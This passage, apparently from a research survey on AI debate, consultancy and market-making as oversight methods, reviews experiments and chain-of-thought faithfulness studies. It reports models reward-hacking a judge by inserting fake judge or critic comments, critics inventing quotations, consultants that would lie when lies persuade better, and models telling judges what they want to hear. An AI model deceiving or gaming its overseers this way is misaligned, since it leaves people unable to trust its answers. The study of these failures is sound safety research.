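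The researcher also worried that judges would stop paying attention once a model that chooses its own side became fairly reliable. One remedy is to focus supervision on the cases where the model is likely to be wrong. There, its chance of being right might be back near 50%, much as if a coin flip had decided which side it argued.

Khan, the lead author of the 2024 debate experiments, made a more basic objection, which was that how convincing an argument is depends on the judge and the protocol. Khan could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who heard only one of them might accept either. A judge who heard both could compare them and would have to reject one. In debate, the judge's probabilities for the two answers have to add up to 1, so making the false side less convincing makes the true side more convincing. In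 consultancy, the judge hears only one argument and could give it 90% whichever side it supported.

Khan therefore sees no reason to assume that T > F in consultancy, even if the truth has an advantage in debate. If falsehoods are more convincing, letting the model choose its answer makes things worse. If the engineer's numbers were swapped, so that the best case for the truth reached 65% and the best case for the lie reached 80%, the open consultant would lie every time, while the assigned-side consultant would still defend the truth half the time. Khan expects this to matter most when the judge knows far less than the AI, and less when the main problem is a scheming AI.

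Roger agreed that open consultancy will probably do worse than debate for very capable AI systems, especially those that gain little from reasoning before they choose, because the way arguments interact matters, but thought that when this starts to matter, and for which tasks, is an empirical question. Roger also conceded that the post may have overstated the advantage of open consultancy over assigned-side consultancy, but maintained that people should be able to identify the kinds of question on which the judge has no useful signal.

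Khan's objection also applies to the toy cases. Each assumes that the truth is more convincing on average, which is what a supervisor most needs to find out.

Even if T > F, open consultancy can't correct an honest mistake. Commenting on the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, Roger described open consultancy as a way to extract what a model believes, not to catch its errors. If the consultant has missed the flaw in the program, it answers "no" and sincerely defends that answer.

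Roger most wanted to see an experiment that trains a consultant to be as convincing as possible and checks whether it starts defending answers it thinks are wrong because they are easier to argue for. A stricter version would add a small bonus for bad answers. With a bonus of 0.02, the consultant in the original example would still lose 0.13 by lying. If it stayed honest, the reward must really favour honesty, but if it started lying, its earlier honesty might have been luck.

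Some failures would affect open consultancy and debate equally. A model that can cause a catastrophe with a few actions might give a few bad answers before training corrects it. A model could also avoid ever trying its best arguments, so that training never reinforces them.

### The market-making loop

Market-making drops the chosen side as well. For a yes-or-no question, *AI safety via market making* describes this loop:

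1. The predictor gives the probability that the judge will say "yes" at the end.
2. The arguer, which can question the predictor, writes the argument that it expects to change this probability most.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new prediction.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the predictions stop changing. The judge then reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

Training lowers a number called the loss for each model. If p is a prediction, p′ is the next prediction and q is the judge's final probability, the losses at each step are:

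- Predictor: −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)
- Arguer: −|p′ − p|

The predictor's loss is lowest when p equals q, and the arguer's is lowest when the prediction moves as far as possible in either direction.

Suppose each argument may point to only one thing in the engineer's program, and the engineer finally puts the chance of a flaw at 90%. With natural logarithms, three rounds might go like this:

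| Round | Prediction | Argument | Next prediction | Arguer's loss | Predictor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | The login page has an unchecked input | 75% | −0.55 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 75% | A filter cleans all input before it reaches that page | 30% | −0.45 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 30% | The filter doesn't run for the mobile app | 90% | −0.60 | 1.12 |

No further argument moves the prediction from 90%. The predictor's loss there is 0.33, the lowest possible given the engineer's final view. Training on many such questions should teach the predictor to anticipate the arguments and start close to the prediction it would otherwise reach only after seeing them.

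The name comes from prediction markets. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the engineer says "yes" and is priced at 20 cents. A trader who knows about the unchecked input can buy 100 contracts for $20, then reveal the input, which raises their value to $75. At 75 cents, a trader who knows about the filter can profit by betting on "no". Traders can profit from any argument that would move the price, so if the price stays the same, it already reflects all the arguments they could make.

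For questions with many possible answers, the predictor assigns a probability to every answer the judge might write, and the arguer tries to change this whole distribution. Hubinger sees this as an advantage over debate, in which the judge hears arguments for only two answers.

### An arguer with no side

The arguer in the table argues for a flaw, then against one, then for one again. It earns 0.45 for mentioning the filter, which a debater committed to "yes" would have kept quiet about and left its opponent to find. Because the arguer can earn more by finding evidence against its own last argument, it has none of the committed debater's reasons to hide a mistake.

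The same incentive could expose lies. Hubinger suggests saving a copy of the arguer with each argument, as in cross-examination. If the arguer makes up a filter, its next version can question the saved copy, show the judge the contradiction and earn a reward for moving the prediction back. A well-trained predictor would learn that such lies are always exposed and would stop reacting to them, so the arguer would gain nothing by lying.

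### Why the arguer must care only about the current step

This depends on the arguer being myopic, meaning that it tries to do well on the current step and ignores later ones. Suppose the arguer knows all three facts from the start and may now put them in one argument. A myopic arguer tells the engineer everything at once, which moves the prediction from 20% to 90% and earns 0.70. An arguer that tries to maximize its total reward over several steps can earn more by first misleading the predictor and then correcting it. If it releases the facts one at a time, as in the table, it earns 0.55 + 0.45 + 0.60 = 1.60.

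Hubinger found that an older proposal by Katja Grace had the same weakness. Grace suggested paying a liar whenever the liar's information changes your mind. Paul Christiano concluded that this wouldn't work, because a liar who plans ahead would split the information into tiny pieces to collect more payments.

Hubinger counts market-making's need for myopia as an advantage. A debater has to plan across the speeches within a debate but not across debates, so a supervisor would have to check how far ahead it plans. In market-making, the supervisor only has to check whether the arguer plans beyond the current step at all, which should be easier. Hubinger proposes that the judge, with the predictor's help, estimate the probability that each model is planning ahead, and that training penalise the models accordingly, but says it is still unknown whether this would work.

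*From Competition to Coordination* tests market-making by prompting one model to play both roles. It doesn't train the model for either role, so the test provides no evidence about these incentives.

### What a settled prediction means

A stable prediction is an estimate of what the judge would believe after hearing every argument, and that belief may differ from the truth. Hubinger accepts that some false arguments might remain more convincing than any true one, even after the judge has heard all the replies.

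Predictions can also settle too early. A commenter named Ofer imagined an opening argument that persuades the judge to adopt an extreme view and read nothing else. Later arguments would have no effect, so the predictions would stop changing immediately.

Another commenter asked about questions that take people far longer to think through than any used in training. An educated person in 1690 might have wondered whether liberal democracy was a good idea, and people are still working on that question today. If training always stopped after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor might only report what the judge would think at that point, which could be close to random. Hubinger would stop training only when predictions converge, but couldn't say how the predictor would behave on much harder questions. Hubinger guessed that simply scaling up the methods of the time would produce a deceptive model.

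### Claims the judge can't check

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, argued in the comments that the judge has a harder job in market-making than in debate. A debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, while a market-making judge has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments without any reason to trust whoever wrote them.

Shah's example is adding up a long list of numbers when each argument may mention only two numbers and their sum. A debate about 1,024 numbers can halve the list ten times, as in the prime-counting example, until one number remains for the judge to check. The judge can accept the undisputed half without checking it, because the opponent had an incentive to attack it if it was wrong. In market-making, the judge has no reason to believe an unchecked claim about half the list, so the arguer has to show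 all 1,023 additions.

Shah compared market-making to the complexity class NP, which contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Debate corresponds to PSPACE, which most theorists believe is much larger.

Hubinger's fix was to let the arguer cite the predictor's predictions. The judge accepts only two kinds of argument. For a list with one number, the arguer may say that the sum is that number. For a longer list, the arguer may cite the predictor's sum for each half and add the two together.

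A predictor might be asked for the sum of the list 4, 7, 1, 6. If it is wrong about any single number, the arguer can correct it, so a predictor that leaves the arguer nothing to exploit must get these right. It must then also be right about the sums of the two halves, 11 and 7. If it predicts 20 for the whole list, the arguer points out that its own predictions for the halves add up to 18, and the judge agrees. By the same reasoning, the predictor must be right about lists of any length, and it gives the total immediately, before anyone argues.

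In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger extended this from sums to computations in general. The judge checks one step of the computation and relies on the predictor for the rest. With optimal models, market-making can then solve any problem in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. If the models may also point the judge to texts too long to read in full, it can solve any problem that a computer can solve at all. Hubinger notes that a judge who knew the predictor was optimal would have reason to trust the answer, but couldn't necessarily verify it.

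A commenter objected that such proofs can't establish that a real system is safe, because no physical machine could be optimal on problems this hard. Shah thought it was still useful to know what would happen at the optimum, and trusted learning algorithms more when they came with such proofs.

### Circular arguments

Shah's main worry about the repair was that the predictor would still often be wrong during training. The arguer could then cite a wrong prediction, and the judge would reward the models as if it were right.

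With lists of numbers, every claim rests on claims about shorter lists, until the judge can check one directly. Other arguments may be circular. The arguer could defend "8 − 5 = 2" by saying that the predictor gives 8 for 2 + 5, and defend "2 + 5 = 8" by saying that it gives 2 for 8 − 5. The mistake is obvious here, but Shah asks readers to imagine equations so long that the judge can check how one follows from the other but can't check whether either is true.

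Another commenter suggested that judges should find arguments from simpler cases more convincing, especially if they know a half-trained predictor is more reliable on those. Correct answers would then spread from easy questions to harder ones. Shah and the commenter agreed that this is less natural outside mathematics because it often isn't clear there which case is simpler. Hubinger thought a judge could in theory insist on ever-smaller claims for any question a computer can answer, but Shah didn't expect real judges to manage it.

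Shah thought debate would work somewhat better against circular arguments, because the judge sees a whole line of argument and the opponent can point out a short circle. If the circle is too long to fit into the debate, Shah hoped for a draw rather than a win for the dishonest side.

### Coin flips

Shah also doubted that the predictions would settle at all. If the predictor always gave the true answer and never changed it, the arguer would get no reward, so it would have an incentive to look for ways to change the predictions.

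Suppose someone has flipped 1,000 coins and 600 came up heads. The models can see every coin, but the judge sees only those the arguer reveals, one per round for ten rounds. The judge counts the heads seen and assumes that half of the unseen coins are heads, so the judge's estimate of the number of heads starts at 500 and rises or falls by 0.5 each round.

If the arguer reveals coins at random, the judge ends up at about 501 on average. The predictor can see that the answer is 600, but it does best by predicting about 501. Each new coin then moves the prediction by about half a coin, because the predictor couldn't know which coin would come next. The arguer earns something every round, and the predictions never reach 600.

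Shah was less sure what would happen if there were enough rounds to reveal every coin, but suspected that the arguer would sometimes reveal nothing. The predictor then couldn't tell how much the judge would end up seeing, and would have to keep adjusting.

Hubinger replied that an arguer behaving this way isn't myopic in the required sense. The arguer should treat the predictor as given and choose the best argument for the current step, ignoring how its own habits have shaped what the predictor learned. Shah answered that random revealing earns more than nothing at every step, so training that rewards each step separately could still produce it. Hubinger agreed that ordinary training wouldn't guarantee the right kind of myopia and that developers would have to add another constraint.

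Shah guessed that market-making wouldn't converge on the truth in the coin example, even with unlimited data and computing power. Debate has an advantage here because it is a zero-sum game, and Shah thought one could prove that two debaters trained against each other would converge on the game's equilibrium.

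## Experiments with AI debaters and consultants

The first experiment on debate is still the most direct test of commitment. Later experiments mostly compare debate with consultancy, or chosen sides with assigned ones, and a few let AI systems change their answers.

### The digit experiment

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested their proposal on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Two players see an image that the judge can't. They take turns revealing one pixel of the pen stroke, up to a total of four or six. They can't lie about a pixel, but they can choose misleading ones. One player argues for the true digit, and the other tries to get the judge to pick a wrong one.

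The judge is a small neural network that gives each of the ten digits a score. Irving and colleagues trained it to recognise digits from a few random pixels, then left it unchanged. If the liar must commit, it names a digit before the first pixel is revealed, and the judge compares only that digit's score with the true digit's. Otherwise, the liar wins if any wrong digit gets the highest score.

The players needed no training because a search program chose each pixel after trying 10,000 continuations of the game against the judge. To give the committed liar its best lie, the researchers played nine games for each picture, one for each wrong digit, and counted the picture as a win for the liar if it won any of them.

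| Pixels | Who moves first | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, no commitment | Honest player wins, commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 48.2% | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 48.2% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Mean | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 59.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 59.4% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Mean | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment raises the honest player's mean win rate by about 25 percentage points with four pixels and about 14 with six. The gain is largest when the liar moves second and so makes the last move. An uncommitted liar can then look at all the pixels already revealed and use the last one to support whichever wrong digit is closest. A committed liar gains little from moving last, so the order of play hardly matters.

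The lies that still worked were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players may reveal only pixels of the pen stroke. Under this rule, the honest player can't prove that a 5 isn't an 8, because that would require revealing the empty space where an 8 would have ink. Commitment doesn't help here, because the same lie works whatever the honest player reveals.

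Commitment also shortens the judge's list from ten digits to two, which confounds the comparison. Suppose the picture shows a 4, the liar wants the judge to answer 9, and the pixels lead the judge to rank 7 first, 4 second and 9 third. With commitment, the honest player wins because the judge ranks 4 above 9. Without it, the judge answers 7 and the liar wins, even though neither player was aiming for 7. Some of the gain from commitment may come from ruling out such mistakes, but the experiment has no condition that would show how much.

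How much the confound matters depends on how well a liar can predict the judge's ranking. The search program had full access to the judge, so it would still have won if the rules had let it name a digit at the end, because it would have named 7. A debater that had to guess the ranking might have named 9 and lost. The results without commitment probably overstate how well a liar without full access to the judge would do.

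The experiment also can't show entrenchment, because the honest player knows the true digit from the start and never has a mistake to defend.

The later experiments by Khan, Kenton, Elasky and their colleagues don't fill this gap, because they hold the answer under debate fixed in every condition. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let AI systems change their answers but also gave them a different goal. None of these experiments varies commitment alone. Many of them also give the judge only two answers, so naming the lie early doesn't put the liar at a disadvantage.

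### Answers that the AI would have chosen

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro argue before judge models that were equally capable or weaker. They used nine sets of two-answer questions. In three sets, only the debaters could read an article that contained the answer. In five, the judge had the same information as the debaters, and in the last, everyone could also see an image. When the researchers chose which answer each AI argued for, judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all three types of question.

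The researchers then looked at the cases where the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. The model's own answer was right on 88% of the article questions, 84% of the questions without an article and 71% of the image questions. A judge could therefore score well by accepting every answer, so the useful comparison is between cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong.

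Consultants convinced judges about equally often in both cases. When there was an opponent, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers and somewhat more of the right ones, which didn't always improve their overall accuracy. On the article questions, where the model's right answers outnumbered its wrong ones by about seven to one, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with either method, and weaker judges did worse with debate.

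The entrenchment account predicted that judges who hear only a model's defence of its own answers would accept false answers about as readily as true ones. The exposure account also predicted that an opponent would help, so the results don't favour either account.

These models also still had assigned sides. One that chooses knowing that it will have to convince a judge might choose differently.

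### A critic that can agree

The models that Elasky and colleagues tested in May 2026 chose their own answers. The critic reads the proposer's solution and records "agree" or "disagree" before the speeches begin. In the consultancy condition, the same proposer defends the same solution without a critic, so comparing the two conditions measures what the critic adds.

The models worked on 976 programming problems and on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out rules from examples of coloured grids. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right and wrong solutions, so a judge that accepts everything scores poorly.

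| Task | Debater | Judge | Share solved alone, debater / judge | Change in judge's macro-F1 from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | +14.0 |
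| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | +15.7 |

The two small changes could be due to chance. The first gain in the table fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, mainly because the judge then did better with consultancy.

In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. The exposure account predicts this pattern for commitment, but here the critic produced it, since the proposer couldn't withdraw its solution in either condition.

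Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Without a critic, the gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in 16% to 31%, and it often just summarised the disagreement. In June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added a set of mathematics problems and described the condition more simply, as a minimum level of capability that the judge has to reach.

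Rebuttals made no measurable difference. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening speech reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. This fits poorly with the theory that a fixed claim helps because the opponent can pursue it over several turns until a liar can no longer evade the challenge. However, a finished program may leave little to pursue, because it either passes its tests or fails them, and the proposer can't later claim to have meant something else. Elasky and colleagues also used models not trained to debate, and they leave open whether rebuttals would be useful in training.

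When critics had to commit before writing their speeches, most of their mistakes were agreeing with wrong solutions. The requirement could have produced many bad objections instead, since a critic that wrongly recorded "disagree" had to come up with an objection.

### Arguing against one's own beliefs

Someone who defends a false answer may believe it, so in their 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues measured what models believed before having them argue. They asked four models 300 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, five times each. They then reworded the questions and dropped every one on which any model changed its view, which left 145.

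These models tended to choose the judge's side when the judge disagreed with them, but they rarely abandoned their own view if they had no description of the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched to the judge's side more often when they expected no opponent, while OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o did so more often when they expected one.

Open consultancy relies on a model defending what it believes. These models hadn't been trained to persuade this judge and had only a short description to go on, yet they often chose the side that looked more likely to convince the judge. Because the questions have no right answers, the experiment can't show whether models would do the same when they know one side is false.

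Models argued more successfully for what they believed. Carro and colleagues rated four models with the Elo system from chess, in which wins raise a player's rating, and all four had higher ratings when they defended their own view. The same was true in consultancy, whether the model chose its side or the researchers assigned it.

This seems to support the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge's own views could also explain it. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually favoured the same side of a question whoever argued for it. Its verdicts on a given question agreed 78% to 86% of the time, depending on the protocol. If the judge shares many of the debaters' moral views, a debater that defends its own belief is often arguing for what the judge already thinks.

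The arguments showed no sign that the models had trouble defending the other side. Carro and colleagues asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare arguments that the same debater wrote for and against its own belief. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Those arguments also contained more attacks on the opponent. A judge who favors polished arguments could therefore reward a model for saying what it doesn't believe.

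### Letting the answer change

Debaters usually cannot concede. In a 2026 experiment, for example, Carro and colleagues told debaters to defend their assigned statement until the end and never concede.

Jiang and colleagues removed this restriction. They first had two models answer difficult multiple-choice questions independently, and kept 620 cases in which the models disagreed and one of them was right. In the debate condition, each model defended its original answer for five turns. In the other condition, which they call disagreement resolution, the models shared the goal of finding the right answer. At each turn, each model did the following:

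1. It identified the crux, the specific premise or step on which the two disagreed.
2. It updated its confidence in the two answers.
3. It kept its answer or adopted the other model's.

The exchange ended when the models agreed, or after five turns. A weaker model then read the transcript and gave the final answer. The table shows the judges' accuracy, averaged over three sets of questions. "Separate consultants" means that each model argued for its own answer without seeing the other's arguments.

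| Models arguing | Judge | Judge alone | Separate consultants | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o-mini | 18% | 62% | 56% | 57% |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemma-3-4B | 20% | 57% | 49% | 56% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-4o-mini | 19% | 57% | 48% | 67% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Gemma-3-4B | 20% | 52% | 45% | 68% |

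Disagreement resolution beats debate in every row, by an average of 12.9 points. But Jiang and colleagues both let the models switch answers and changed their goal, and the results with separate consultants suggest that the goal matters. The consultants were just as committed to their answers as the debaters, yet judges did about eight points better with them. Much of debate's poor performance may therefore come from the adversarial exchange rather than the ban on switching. A clearer test would let debaters change their answers while still trying to win, or stop cooperative models from changing theirs.

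The advantage also depends on the judge. For the first pair of models, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the judges by how well they did alone. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge, but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues think stronger judges can learn from watching two models attack each other's arguments, whereas weaker ones get confused.

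In disagreement resolution, the models ended up agreeing in at least 96% of cases, which left the judge little to decide. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an agreement trap. This happened in roughly four cases out of ten with GPT-4o and Claude, and the judge almost never caught the error. A judge who ignored the discussion and always chose Claude's first answer would have scored about 64%, better than any method in the table for that pair.

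Entrenchment would be a strong objection to commitment if models that were free to switch mostly moved towards the truth. Jiang and colleagues report how often each model kept or changed right and wrong answers, which gives the following rates per turn:

| Model | Switched when its answer was wrong | Switched when its answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% |
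| GLM-4.6 | 69% | 59% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 27% |

GPT-4o gave up right answers as readily as wrong ones, so letting it switch did nothing to correct its mistakes. Kimi was much better at keeping right answers and giving up wrong ones, and the pair that included it gained the most from disagreement resolution. Both methods also depend on honest participants, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. A dishonest model that is allowed to revise its answer could refuse to, or could persuade an honest model to give up a correct answer.

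*From Competition to Coordination* tests a simplified version of market-making. One copy of a model is the predictor, which gives a claim and its reasoning with each probability, and a second copy is the arguer. They continue until three consecutive probabilities are within 0.2 of one another or the predictor has answered ten times.

The test compares the predictor's last answer with its first on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. Qwen models gained an average of 6 to 10 percentage points in accuracy, depending on the set. GPT and Llama models gained less, and on one of the ethics sets they lost about a point. Individual models varied widely. Llama 70B gained 17 points on questions about common misconceptions, while both gpt-oss models lost accuracy on four of the five sets.

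This is very different from Hubinger's proposal. With no training and no separate judge, the model is only revising its own opinion. The stopping rule is also loose. A model whose last three probabilities are 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60 counts as settled, although it has just changed its answer from "no" to "yes".

The gains show that some models improve on their first answer when they may revise it, as the entrenchment account predicts. But the last answer also comes after much more computation than the first. Without a comparison where the model reconsiders the question several times without any arguments, it isn't clear how much the arguments contributed. The test also assumes that both copies argue in good faith, although the second copy's only goal is to move the probability.

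### What training does to a critic

The models in these experiments only followed instructions. Training might change their behaviour, because it rewards whatever persuades the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) presents the first evidence that training debaters can make judges significantly more accurate. But its debaters were assigned sides, so training couldn't affect which answers they argued for.

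In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a mathematics solver that chose its own answers. The same model played the critic, and a weaker judge decided only whether each final answer was right. For comparison, they also trained a solver without a critic, a setup close to open consultancy.

Without a critic, the solver's accuracy rose at first and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It had learned to get a high reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Most often, it added comments to its solutions that appeared to come from the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions had such comments. Roger had wanted to know whether a consultant trained to convince would defend answers it thinks are wrong. This solver learned to win with wrong answers, but the experiment doesn't show whether it knew they were wrong.

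Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. With the critic, it then stayed near its peak. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, but that would be impossible on problems that nobody can check.

Kenton and colleagues tried two sets of instructions for the critic. In the first, they told it to be an "Honest Broker" that confirmed right solutions and pointed out only errors that changed the answer. In the second, they told it to give the strongest evidence against the solution. If it couldn't find an error, it had to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking and never suggest that the solution was correct.

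Both critics often conceded early in training that a solution was right, but by the end they rarely did. They pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped, but they also quibbled over the wording of problems, asking for instance whether a number had to be real or could be complex. They conceded less because the reward makes the solver's gain the critic's loss, so a critic gets nothing for persuading the judge to accept a right solution. The critic therefore had a side to argue before it read the solution, even though its instructions allowed it to agree.

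The evidence for this is weaker than for the accuracy results. Kenton and colleagues combined four debate runs in their main comparison, and only one of them used different instructions. The finding that the critics behaved alike comes from reading transcripts.

Instructions had just as little lasting effect on the solver. When the researchers told it to give wrong answers, it did so at first, and sometimes revealed this by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With training, it began solving the problems correctly again and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. The solver could get more reward by choosing a better answer, whereas the critic could get more only by arguing against whatever it was shown.

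A one-sided critic can still be useful if the judge can tell good objections from bad ones. In early runs with no length limit, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues limited objections to between 50 and 150 words. When the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning, critics invented quotations from the solution and accused the solver of misreading the problem. With this weaker judge, letting the solver reply kept the judge more accurate and improved the solver's answers, although the replies were full of capital letters and accusations. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference, much as Elasky and colleagues found.

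Kenton and colleagues discuss, alongside their own experiment, a similar one in which another team got a worse result. That team's solver also gave more correct answers during training, but its critics learned to make harsh, spurious objections, and the judge rejected correct solutions more and more often. Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team's model could already solve most of the problems before training. On such problems, a critic rewarded only when the judge rejects a solution has few real errors to find.

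When the other team gave critics two turns, some learned to call the solution correct in the first turn and attack it in the second, after the solver had used its only reply. A rule like Elasky and colleagues', which holds the critic to its first verdict, would prevent this reversal but not spurious objections, because a critic with the same reward could start with one.

The obvious remedy is to reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether by attacking the solution or defending it. Kenton and colleagues tried this using the true answers. In one run, the critic only had to say whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In another, it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to persuade.

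## Experiments on how a fixed answer changes a model's own reasoning

In the last of these experiments, the reward gave critics a side before they had read the solution. A model with no assigned side can also have its answer before it starts to reason, which makes its chain of thought post-hoc reasoning even though the answer appears last.

Wei and colleagues (2022) found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that large models solved many more school mathematics problems when they wrote out their steps before the answer. When the models wrote the steps after the answer, they did about as well as when they wrote no steps at all.

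But writing the reasoning first doesn't guarantee that the answer comes from it. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models worked examples in which the right option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, and on some tasks the answer rarely changed.

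### Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer inside the model. They tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement fits an ordering puzzle, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", so at that colon the model had read the question but written nothing.

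As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at the colon for 500 questions of each kind. They subtracted the average of the activations that led to "no" from the average of those that led to "yes". The resulting direction works as a probe, a simple test for one piece of information in a model's activations. The more closely the activations for a new question line up with this direction, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes".

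They also changed the reasoning in two ways on questions the models had answered correctly. In one, they replaced the reasoning with three dots and asked for the answer. In the other, they had GPT-5 edit the reasoning slightly so that it implied the opposite answer. The table gives averages over the five models. A probe score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Question type | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe score | Answer changed when reasoning was removed | Answer changed when reasoning was misleading |
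|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78% | 80% | 0.996 | 7% | 68% |
| Social acceptability | 86% | 86% | 0.996 | 1% | 18% |
| Sport | 72% | 82% | 0.91 | 24% | 36% |
| Ordering puzzles | 69% | 78% | 0.75 | 6% | 32% |

On anachronism and social questions, the probe predicts the model's answer almost perfectly before the model writes anything, even when that answer is wrong. The models got about a fifth of the anachronism questions wrong, so a probe that detected only the correct answer would have scored much lower.

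The probe did worst on the ordering puzzles, where reasoning also raised accuracy by about 10 points. The models seem to work out many of these answers as they write, but that doesn't always make the answers better. The smallest Gemma model had one of the lowest probe scores on the puzzles, and it got 62% of them right with or without reasoning.

Removing the reasoning had little effect, which Cox and colleagues take as evidence that the answer already existed. This test has a weakness, because 94% of the puzzle answers stayed the same without the reasoning even though the probe often couldn't detect them beforehand. A model may be able to work out an easy answer at the moment it has to give one.

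An answer formed early may still be easy to change. Misleading reasoning changed 68% of the answers to the anachronism questions, even though the probe had predicted those answers almost perfectly in advance.

### Steering a model towards the wrong answer

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction affects the answer. They used steering, which means changing a model's activations while it writes. On questions the model had answered correctly, they added or subtracted the "yes" direction at every step after the prompt. For comparison, they pushed the activations equally far in a random direction.

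Random pushes flipped up to about half of the answers, roughly as many as you would expect if the model were guessing. Pushes along the probe's direction flipped more answers than random ones did, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models.

The reasoning changed along with the answer. In one example, the steered model invented a premise to support its answer. It wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player and concluded that an implausible sentence was plausible. In another, the model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" to be implausible, an answer its premises didn't support.

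GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning behind the flipped answers. In a sample of 200, it found:

- 47 with a false premise and a conclusion that followed from it
- 40 with true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow
- 108 with both faults
- 5 with neither, which must be errors by GPT-5-mini, since all the answers were wrong

When GPT-5-mini classified the same 200 again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

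The 47 would worry a judge most, because each is a coherent argument built on a false fact. The 108 are harder to interpret because their share grew as the steering got stronger, so damage to the model probably caused some of them. Steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have influenced the answer directly, which could explain the 40 unsupported conclusions. Because the researchers forced these wrong answers on the models, we can't use the counts to estimate how often a model invents premises for a mistake of its own.

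All five models had been trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length, as newer models are. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on gpt-oss-20b, which has had that further training, the probe did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms. Steering flipped hardly more answers than random pushes, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suspect that models trained this way settle most answers during the reasoning.

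### When reasoning models settle on an answer

Larger reasoning models do sometimes decide early, as Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Theater*. They tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B at many points in the models' reasoning, using three methods: applying a probe, interrupting the model to make it answer, and having a different model read the reasoning so far and report whether it had indicated an answer. If the first two methods succeed long before the third, the model has an answer that its text doesn't yet reveal.

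This happened often on MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer became predictable at about the same rate with all three methods, as one would expect if the reasoning were producing it. For gpt-oss-120B, the gap between the methods was also smaller on the science questions but didn't disappear. Stopping the models once the probe was confident cut the text they generated by up to 80% on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

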